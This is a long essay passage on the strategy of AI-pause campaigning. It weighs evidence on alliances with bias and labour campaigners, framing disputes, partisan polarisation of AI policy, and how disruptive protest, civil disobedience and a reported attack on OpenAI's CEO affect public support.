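Campaigners on bias, labour and surveillance have reasons to be wary of an alliance. Many argue that talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people whom AI already harms, such as people wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made this argument in 2023. That year Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called extinction risk a "ghost story" that was taking over the debate about regulation. Critics also suspect that AI companies would rather debate future machines than their current products.

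In 2026, Whittaker nevertheless signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a clause on superintelligence. She may have come to take the danger more seriously, or decided that limits on the companies were worth having whatever the reason for them.

#### The three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of the objection, the claim that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

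Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five items about AI causing a catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or nothing, and then had them rate various outcomes. In February, they asked what AI was capable of causing. They worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

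The table gives the average effect of reading about catastrophe, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

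The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible in both experiments that asked about AI's capabilities. The change was modest, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as we would expect from five short items. If anything, people also became more inclined to believe that AI could cause present harms.

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result here that supports the objection. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. The fall could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and if none were true, the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce three or four positive results (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After they adjusted for this, the fall had a p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold.

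The fall did not recur in the June experiment. A rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that the June result is compatible with effects from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A simple average of the May and June results gives a fall of about 0.15 points. Reading about extinction could still distract people slightly from the seriousness of present harms, but a large effect is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, and people still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

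#### Money and lawmakers' time

The experiments compared people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. They did not test what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about bias, as it can when a newspaper editor has room for only one. Participants also read the headlines in a single sitting, while critics are worried about years of coverage.

A finding about public concern also can't show who will get funding. People can worry about both extinction and facial recognition, and worrying about one may make them more alert to the other. But a foundation can't give the same dollar to two organisations, and a parliamentary committee can't spend the same hours on both superintelligence and surveillance.

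The evidence from 2023, when extinction risk first became prominent, is mixed on whether it drew money and attention away from AI's other harms. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than in its earlier grants. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. Nobody knows what the funders and ministers would have done without the debate about extinction.

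According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on getting institutions to take existential risk seriously. Campaigners against bias lost nothing if those donors would otherwise have paid for malaria research, but they may have lost a great deal if the money would have gone to other work on AI.

Pause advocates can ease the burden on their allies by volunteering some time for the allies' campaigns. If PauseAI volunteers wrote to their representatives in support of limits on facial recognition, campaigners against surveillance would have more help. The two groups could still end up competing for the same hearing, so they would benefit from agreeing beforehand on which bill to push first.

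## How broader appeals can lose existing supporters

When a campaign starts talking about jobs or data centres to reach new people, its existing supporters hear it too. Some may think it has hidden its real purpose, or object to its new arguments or allies. Sociologists recorded many such disputes in the peace movement of the 1980s. On AI, most of the evidence comes from debates on online forums, which can show that particular people were unhappy but not how many left the campaign.

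### Losing sight of the real reason

Peace campaigners sometimes hired rock and punk bands to bring people to disarmament rallies. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, called this *frame extension*, in which a group takes up interests that have little to do with its aims but matter to the people it wants to recruit.

A campaign that moves from job losses to superintelligence is closer to frame bridging, because in both cases companies are making machines that replace human judgement. A campaign over copyright looks more like frame extension, since paying artists would not make superintelligence safer.

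Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, reviewed later research and found that extending a frame to cover new concerns tended to cause disputes over purity, efficiency and turf. In a pause group, members might ask whether the group still cares about extinction, why volunteers are spending time on copyright, and whether the group should leave trade unions to speak about jobs.

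The clearest complaint of this kind in AI campaigning is the safety researcher's criticism that PauseAI's British branch strays from the risk of extinction. That was a single comment under an essay, and it does not show that any supporters left.

Newcomers can also change what a group stands for. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes how this happened to Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition formed in 1977. Older peace groups dominated it at first, but it recruited local activists, many of whom cared more about nuclear power stations than about weapons. These newcomers soon outnumbered the founders, attracted more press coverage and pushed the coalition to oppose everything nuclear. The older groups thought the newcomers lacked a coherent plan.

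PauseAI could face the same problem in Australia, where many recruits have other priorities. Da Rui and Fournes list drift among the main dangers of rapid growth. National groups must follow a charter, and the central organisation can stop them from using PauseAI's name. These rules protect the demand for a pause, but volunteers who are tired of hearing about copyright can still leave.

A campaign is more likely to lose supporters by adding a new demand than by adding a new reason for its existing one. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, describe two early splits in America's National Organization for Women. Conservative members from Ohio left when it backed abortion rights, and many trade unionists left when it backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have struck down labour protections for women that their unions had won. Those members thought the new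 policies were wrong. Someone who supports an AI pause because they fear extinction can ignore a leaflet about AI's effect on artists much more easily than a policy they consider harmful.

### Popular arguments that informed supporters doubt

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a planned Google data centre in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as residents of the surrounding district. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, pointed out that the figure was far too high. Hao corrected it and traced the mistake to confusion over units.

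Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has supplied AI safety with many of its supporters and much of its money. If a pause campaign had repeated the original figure, these supporters would have been the people most likely to check it. Nobody has counted how many supporters a campaign loses over a mistake like this.

False claims can still attract recruits. Benford and Snow note that a message's appeal depends on whether its audience finds the evidence believable, not whether the evidence is sound. The campaign may therefore notice the new members a false claim brings in without realizing that better-informed members are leaving because of it.

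Some popular arguments also contradict the case for a pause. Pollex (2026), in *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement*, surveyed 152 people who work on climate change, mostly for American campaign groups. A third never used AI in their work, and in focus groups people who avoided it described it as inaccurate and unreliable. Pause advocates, however, fear that AI is becoming dangerously capable. A leaflet calling chatbots useless might appeal to campaigners who avoid AI, but committed pause supporters would think it false, and so might the quarter of Pollex's respondents who used AI every day.

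A campaigner can reconcile the two views by explaining that a system can make absurd mistakes and still be good enough at hacking to do serious damage. This explanation is longer than "AI doesn't work", but it will not embarrass the campaign when the next model works better.

### Partners that supporters do not want

When FLI called for a six-month pause in March 2023, its letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper critical of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors responded within ten days. They accused FLI of spreading fear about imaginary future machines while ignoring people AI was already harming. They also wanted regulation, so they were possible allies, but they did not want their work used to support a cause whose priorities they rejected.

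Alliances between left and right can also put off existing supporters. A progressive volunteer might accept Steve Bannon's signature on a statement but refuse to stand beside him at a rally, and a conservative might feel the same about Bernie Sanders. Nobody seems to have surveyed pause supporters about this. The broad coalitions of 2026 show that many organisations will sign joint statements, but not how their members felt about it.

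Supporters may also object to what a partner wants. In one online debate about PauseAI, a critic warned against working with copyright lobbyists, arguing that image generators pose no danger of extinction and that stricter copyright rules would hurt independent researchers who depend on openly available data. Someone else replied that they had met the leader of an Australian voice actors' association and that the two of them agreed on many points, including the need for a government AI safety institute. Both comments could be right, since an association can support a safety institute and still back a copyright bill that hampers researchers.

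Da Rui and Fournes refuse to work with groups they expect to encourage violence, and they are wary of general hostility to AI. They watch for supporters who describe themselves as anti-technology, because they think a reputation for opposing progress would take a long time to undo. But this caution limits who PauseAI can work with, because many people who oppose data centres or generative art dislike AI in general.

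### Becoming one party's cause

A voter who knows little about AI may judge a pause by the politicians who support it. Research summarised in *Who Gets to Come In* (2025) suggests that politicians influence opinion most when an issue is complex or unfamiliar to voters, and for many people superintelligence is both.

In two survey experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) described an imaginary free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. People became less supportive if they heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. By analogy, Sanders could put Republicans off a pause even if no Republican leader spoke against it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula similarly found that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change as Democratic politicians featured more in news coverage of it.

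Another experiment suggests a smaller danger. According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, endorsements from Democrats barely moved Trump supporters in either direction. Trump's own endorsement mattered more. The typical Trump supporter would pay about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed, while Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist such a bill. If that applies to AI, a pause campaign would lose many more Republicans from Trump's opposition than from Sanders's support.

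None of these experiments concerned AI, but the word "safety" has already caused trouble in Washington. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One AI safety blogger's opinion is that earlier campaigns against bias made the word unpopular with the administration, and that officials would discuss extinction once someone explained how it differs from bias.

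#### Whether American opinion is dividing

Three polls from September 2026 found gaps of very different sizes between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large gap in how seriously people take AI's risks. The AP-NORC poll described by Labow found a similar gap on whether AI is developing too fast. But *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found near agreement between the parties when people had to choose between safety and innovation.

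| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

Republicans are less alarmed than Democrats, but most lean towards caution. While 73 per cent of them put safety first, only 28 per cent thought Trump did, and 42 per cent had no opinion of his record on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a similar disagreement with the president in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, though the institute campaigns for limits on AI.

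Neither party has a secure lead on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle the issue. By early October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found a small Democratic lead. The change may be due only to different questions and samples.

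Other evidence suggests that the gap is growing, which a single poll cannot show. *How New Issues Become Polarized* traces American AI policy from 2017, when politicians in both parties could often agree. Agreement became harder once AI touched on subjects that one party already claimed as its own, lobbyists became better organised and legislators proposed stronger rules. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made the sides clearer. In May, The Washington Times (2026) quoted the head of The Harris Poll as saying that the reputations of all the AI companies in its survey except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

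PauseAI tries to avoid taking sides, but whether it looks partisan may depend more on which politicians it works with than on its slogans. In research on anti-nuclear protest, the political scientist Michael Heaney found that the Democratic Party may be more responsive to protesters than the Republican Party. Campaigners who want quick progress will therefore be tempted to work mainly with Democrats, but each new Democratic sponsor makes a pause look more like a Democratic policy.

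### Hostility towards people inside the field

Some of the most useful supporters of AI regulation have worked for the companies it would restrict. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked California's governor to sign SB 1047. Coxon's resignation two years later attracted far more attention. Da Rui and Fournes consider researchers' departures from a laboratory over safety an important signal.

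A campaign can put off supporters by treating everyone at an AI company as an enemy. Holly Elmore's posts about named employees attracted one possible donor and put off another. Their forum comments are the only evidence of this, and two people are too few to tell whether the posts gained or lost money overall.

People may also remember criticism as harsher than it was. In the online debate about PauseAI, a critic said its protesters mostly called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When another participant asked for evidence, the critic found a video in which protesters chanted that the companies "suck" and that two executives were "reckless", and admitted they might have misremembered. Another participant thought the chant was quite tame.

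Avoiding blame altogether could weaken a message's appeal to existing supporters. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that protesters identified more closely with messages that blamed a specific person or organisation than with those that blamed a vague cause. This fits Social Change Lab's finding that anger predicted action. But Ketelaars studied only people who had already joined a protest, so the study could not measure whether blame drove away potential supporters.

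Campaigners can criticize a company and its executives without condemning its safety researchers. Some pause advocates would reject this distinction because they think safety researchers make dangerous companies look respectable. They may hope that public shame will persuade employees to resign, but nobody has shown whether it does or whether it only makes employees less willing to listen.

### When disputes split a movement

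In 1993 the sociologist Robert Benford published a study of disputes among nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. The groups disagreed about what to do, how to present their case so that the most people would act, and whether the main cause of the danger was capitalism, the defence industry, runaway technology or one of the superpowers.

Pause advocates have similar disputes. They disagree about the remedy, with some wanting to ask for a pause and others for a permanent ban. They also disagree about whether to start with job losses or extinction, which is mainly a dispute about presentation, unless some of them think job losses are the real problem.

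Benford found that disputes both harmed and helped the movement. According to Ghaziani and Kretschmer, disputes used up some groups' resources and caused splits, but they also brought members of other groups closer together and let groups divide up the work of explaining the cause. Kretschmer reports that the most radical and the most moderate groups had the worst conflicts, and that some fell apart when they couldn't settle them. Benford studied one city, so the balance may differ elsewhere.

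Whether a dispute leads to a split depends partly on how a group makes decisions. William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups found that groups that formally split often failed, and that centralised groups were better at avoiding splits. But a group may split because it is already failing. Kretschmer points out that splits are also common when there is enough money and public interest to support both the original group and a new one. These splits get less attention because the original group survives.

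Growth makes disputes harder to manage, since new members don't know the old ones and may want different things. PauseAI's rapid growth in September 2026 therefore increased the risk of a split, but probably also made the group more able to survive one. An earlier split had already created a rival, Stop AI, whose founders came from PauseAI's online community and broke away because they wanted to use civil disobedience.

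Separate groups can work well together if each sees the other as useful. The American campaign against the death penalty developed one wing that wanted to abolish executions and another that tried to save individual prisoners in court. Benford and Snow report that the two continued to cooperate. PauseAI and ControlAI could likewise present the danger differently and still cooperate. A disagreement about the remedy would be harder to manage, because a legislature can pass only one version of a bill.

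### Weighing new activists against lost ones

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how a successful message can leave a campaign with fewer activists. Suppose that a broader message reaches a million undecided people and persuades 2 per cent of them, and that 1 per cent of those go on to volunteer:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200 new activists

The campaign already has 5,000 supporters. The new message drives away 10 per cent of them, and half of those who leave were active:

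5,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 250 lost activists

The campaign has persuaded 20,000 people but has 50 fewer activists. The number of activists would not have changed if the campaign had persuaded 2.5 per cent of the undecided people, if 1.25 per cent of the persuaded people had volunteered, or if only 8 per cent of its supporters had left. Larger changes in these percentages can produce a net gain in activists or a much greater loss.

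| Assumption changed | Gained | Lost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 250 | −50 |
| Message persuades 3% | 300 | 250 | +50 |
| Only 5% of supporters leave | 200 | 125 | +75 |
| Half of the lost activists join another pause group | 200 | 125 | +75 for the movement |
| Only 0.5% of persuaded people volunteer | 100 | 250 | −150 |
| 40% of new activists remain after a year | 80 | 250 | −170 |

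The calculation also assumes that a message about extinction would neither win nor lose anyone. Suppose instead that it would persuade 0.5 per cent of the undecided people, and that 4 per cent of supporters would leave whatever the campaign said. The broader message would then gain 150 more activists than the extinction message and lose 150 more, so the campaign would end up with the same number either way.

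Some activists contribute more time than others. If those who leave had each given five hours a week and those who join each give two, the campaign loses 1,250 hours and gains 400. But if a politician counts voters rather than volunteers, 20,000 new sympathisers matter far more than 500 lost supporters. A campaign trying to win a ballot measure could reasonably accept a loss of supporters that would ruin a small group preparing for a march.

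### Why the losses may be smaller than they seem

Supporters may put up with several messages. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that a group is less likely to split if it asks little of its members and lets them belong to other groups. Most people who sign up with PauseAI commit little, so many could ignore a campaign that doesn't interest them. Those who have given up jobs or studies to prevent extinction are the most likely to object, and losing them would hurt a small group most.

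Supporters who dislike one group's message can also move to another group. One organisation can work with unions on jobs, while another talks only about extinction. This helps only if outsiders can tell the organisations apart, which is difficult when two share a name, as PauseAI and PauseAI US do.

Departures are also easier to notice than missed recruits. An angry donor may write a long comment explaining why they will never give again, but a campaign won't hear from a nurse who would have joined if asked to help with AI in hospitals. Campaigners who judge their messages by the complaints they receive will therefore be too cautious about reaching new people. But some supporters leave without telling anyone, and a campaign can miss them too.

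A campaign could measure part of the loss by sending a randomly chosen half of its mailing list a message about jobs and the other half a message about extinction, then comparing how many people unsubscribe. If about 1 per cent normally do, the campaign would need around 2,400 people in each half, or a list of just under 5,000, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 2 per cent. This would miss supporters who stop volunteering but stay on the list, so the campaign should also compare how many people from each half turn up to the next event.

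## How protest tactics affect bystanders and moderate allies

A campaign has less control over who sees a protest than over who receives its emails. The audience includes drivers stuck behind a roadblock and everyone who reads about them the next day. A roadblock is more likely to make the news than a lawful march, but it also annoys more people and can turn them against the protesters.

### The activist's dilemma

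Protesters at the University of California, Berkeley, once blocked the psychologist Matthew Feinberg's path. He supported their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested whether other people react the same way. It included six experiments with 3,399 participants, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020).

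Participants read about a protest by a movement such as animal rights or Black Lives Matter. In some versions the protesters used moderate tactics, and in others they blocked traffic, vandalised property or used inflammatory language. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less.

Sympathisers reacted similarly. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement after reading that activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Extreme protests against Donald Trump even made study participants more willing to support him.

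Feinberg and colleagues trace the loss of support to *identification*, meaning how much people feel they belong with the protesters. Participants judged the extreme protests immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less. Activists do not seem to expect to lose support this way. Of the 121 activists the researchers surveyed, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, which they thought would increase public support.

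Disruptive protests attract press coverage, but protesters cannot control what reporters write. For *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted newspaper mentions of British climate groups. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than any protest by Just Stop Oil, a group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events. Just Stop Oil's small disruptions still overshadowed the march in the newspapers. Articles about the group most often fell under "civil unrest" or crime, and almost a third of those in the Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots".

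James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments leave out disruptive protest's advantage in reaching more people, because they show every protest to the same number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that a report on a march reaches 50,000 people and wins over 2 per cent of them, a gain of 1,000 supporters, while a report on a blockade reaches a million and wins over 0.5 per cent, a gain of 5,000. If the blockade instead caused a net loss of support among 0.5 per cent of readers, the campaign would lose 5,000 supporters, and a larger audience would only increase the loss. To find out whether disruptive protest gains or loses support, researchers have to compare people who read about one with people who read nothing.

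### What people take from the news

Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports preliminary results from a trial in which 2,573 adults each read one news article about disruptive environmental protests and another 649 read none. The researchers collected mainstream British coverage of these protests over two years and picked 100 articles at random, giving those with more readers a higher chance of selection. Just Stop Oil dominated the articles.

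Among people who read nothing, 13 per cent named the environment as one of Britain's top problems. Reading an article raised this by 13 points, to about 26 per cent. Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3 points from 47 per cent, while the share who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change. (The summary writes "13%" without saying that it means points, but a relative rise of 13 per cent would have been too small to detect.)

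The policy result is the least certain, because the raw gap of 3 points is within the usual margin of error of about 4 for a comparison group of 649 people. The finding presumably depends on statistical adjustments. The fall in environmentalist identity may also be less serious than it looks, since some readers may have meant only that they were not like the people in the article. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues which result mattered more, six chose policy support, one chose identity and five thought it was too uncertain to decide.

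A much larger protest also drew attention to its issue. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) surveyed 832 adults beforehand and reached 442 of them again a few weeks afterwards. The share who had heard of the group rose from 9 to 50 per cent, and environmental concern rose slightly. People became more divided about activism but not about the environment, and average support for activism held steady.

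Separate polls found that the share of people who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from about 17 to 27 per cent. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary may have contributed to the rise. Kenward was a member of Extinction Rebellion, which commissioned the surveys. Brick was an independent adviser, though, and the group released the data.

Kenward and Brick also studied 1,441 other people, some of whom saw news about the first day of the protest. A BBC report slightly increased support for the disruption, a video by Extinction Rebellion increased it much more, and a Daily Mail article had no effect. None of the three raised concern about the environment, so the protest may not have caused the national rise in concern.

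### The radical flank effect

Protesters who make themselves unpopular may still help other groups in their movement. The *radical flank effect* is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. A moderate group may look more reasonable by comparison, or people may blame it for what the extreme ones do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In the climate experiment, about 1,650 people first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. The researchers randomly varied the group's demands and tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group that lobbied and held peaceful demonstrations. The table gives average support for the moderate group out of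 100.

| What the first group wanted | It held peaceful marches | It damaged property and threw stones at cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| To end all use of fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

When one group used radical tactics, people liked it much less, but their support for the moderate group rose by about 4 points on average. A radical demand had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group. The animal rights experiment showed a similar pattern, and neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

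These results count against some campaigners' hope that an extreme demand will make a milder one sound sensible. If the results apply to AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would not.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. People who hear about the groups weeks apart may remember only that climate activists throw stones.

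#### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,741 adults for Social Change Lab just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and may have affected both awareness and support. The researchers argue that the summit doesn't explain everything, because it would then have linked growing awareness of Just Stop Oil to growing support for climate policies, and they found no such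 link.

The published figures suggest that the radical flank effect was tiny. On the survey's scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives a rise in support of about 0.02, so by this rough estimate the protests account for at most about a third of the actual rise of 0.06.

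Such gains may not last. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used an AI model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, articles were more favourable to the school strikers of Fridays for Future than expected from coverage of the strikers alone. Comments were also more favourable on left-leaning news sites, but less favourable on right-leaning ones. The benefit disappeared over longer periods.

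#### Attention, the issue and the protesters

These studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A dash means the researchers did not report a result.

| Study | Importance of the issue | Views on the issue | Views of the protesters | Views of a moderate group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feinberg and colleagues | – | Less favourable in five of six experiments | Less favourable | – |
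| Simpson and colleagues | – | No change | Less favourable | More favourable |
| Social Change Lab | – | No clear link | – | Slightly more favourable |
| Kenward and Brick | Higher in separate polls | Slightly more concern | More divided | – |
| Vandeweerdt | Higher | Slightly more policy support | Fewer identify as environmentalists | – |

Disruptive protests mostly harm the reputation of the protesters. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further experiments in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but not the wider climate movement. Only Feinberg and colleagues found clear damage to the cause.

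A campaign for a pause might accept that drawback if its main problem is that too few people are paying attention to the issue. But it also needs volunteers, and people rarely volunteer for a group they do not want to be associated with.

### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

PauseAI holds only lawful protests. Stop AI split from it over civil disobedience and also holds unlawful ones. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore as saying "I kicked them out" about Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter.

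Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025, and two other activists fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Nobody seems to have measured the public's reaction. Feinberg and colleagues found that people condemn protests they see as harming others. A hunger strike mainly harms the striker, so it may draw attention while alienating fewer people than a blockade would. It could also make the activists look unstable to someone who has never heard of the danger they fear.

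Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times between October 2024 and February 2025. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Reichstadter argues that the blockades drew worldwide attention and led to a subpoena for Sam Altman. A member of the activists' legal defence team served it while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter also claims a right of necessity, meaning that people may break a minor law to prevent a much greater harm.

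In June 2026, a jury convicted one protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, over a protest that blocked access to OpenAI's headquarters. The charges were interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026). She received 14 days in jail, with about a week left to serve after credit for time already served (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026).

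Kaufmyn had taught engineering at a local college for 40 years, and Democracy Now! interviewed her from jail. A story about a jailed retired teacher is more sympathetic than one about a locked door, and her jail sentence gave her a chance to explain her actions. But Jacob Coxon's resignation letter also drew wide attention, without anyone breaking the law.

Prison may not deter the most committed activists. For *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026), Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues surveyed 1,375 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's mailing list. Those who had experienced more surveillance, arrests, fines or jail were more willing to take part in rule-breaking protests. The survey cannot show that punishment made them bolder, since people willing to break rules also get arrested more often.

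### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go there and "murder people". He had reportedly suggested that Stop AI abandon nonviolence, and had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of its leaders, during an argument. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Techdirt quotes an internal message in which OpenAI's security team said it had seen no sign of an active threat.

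Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reports that Stop AI distanced itself from its co-founder Kirchner and restated its commitment to nonviolence. In the same response, Stop AI vowed that it would never pause and would win. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* thought this vow inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared Kirchner might hurt them. PauseAI US said its mission was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat", and disclosed that it had organised a lawful protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he co-founded Stop AI.

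On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, though one read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. When the moderators said yes, he stopped posting.

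Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore pointed out that the chat server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that her group vets its volunteers. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. This is a serious objection to stating the danger plainly, since someone who expects to die within two years may decide that a petition is not enough. But two cases are too few to tell whether campaigns make violence more likely or give most frightened people a lawful way to act on their fear. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology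 extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology.

The attack had no visible effect on general opinion, since Pew measured the same level of concern about AI two months later as in 2023. But Pew did not ask about PauseAI, whose reputation was at greater risk.

In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, even violent tactics raised support for moderates, but campaigners would be unwise to expect the same from a real attack. The moderates in the experiments were fictional and had no links to the people throwing stones, whereas reporters found the suspect's messages on PauseAI's server. A group that privately welcomed an attack because it made the group look reasonable would also lose that reputation as soon as anyone found out.

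### Whether the climate results apply to AI

Most British adults had an opinion on climate change long before Just Stop Oil's gantry protests, and a few days of traffic jams were unlikely to reverse it. Feinberg and colleagues likewise think extreme protest has little effect on opinions about a cause that people have debated for decades. Many people have no settled view on AI, so an unpopular protest could reduce support for a pause more than it did for climate policy. A protest could also increase support more, if it is how people first learn that some scientists fear AI could cause human extinction.

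Mayrhofer and colleagues note that most studies with negative results used invented groups, so those studies measured reactions to protesters people had never heard of. Studies of real groups more often find neutral or positive effects, perhaps because people get used to them. A blockade of an AI company would be most people's first encounter with such protesters, which is a reason to expect a negative effect. Extinction Rebellion is a partial counterexample. Only 9 per cent of people knew its name before it blocked London, and concern about the environment still rose slightly, though those people already knew what climate change was.

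PauseAI also lacks the reputation of Friends of the Earth, which half of British adults supported before the M25 protests. Social Change Lab cautions that the radical flank effect may work best in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart. Simpson and colleagues say the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same. Opponents of AI campaigners could easily do this, because the groups are already hard to tell apart. Goldman had to explain to readers how PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI differ. People who think the three are one organisation cannot see one of them as moderate by comparison.

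Allies from outside AI safety, such as teachers' unions and churches, might benefit from the contrast with Stop AI because people are unlikely to mistake them for it. But they also have members and reputations to protect, and could leave a coalition after one frightening headline, regardless of the polls.

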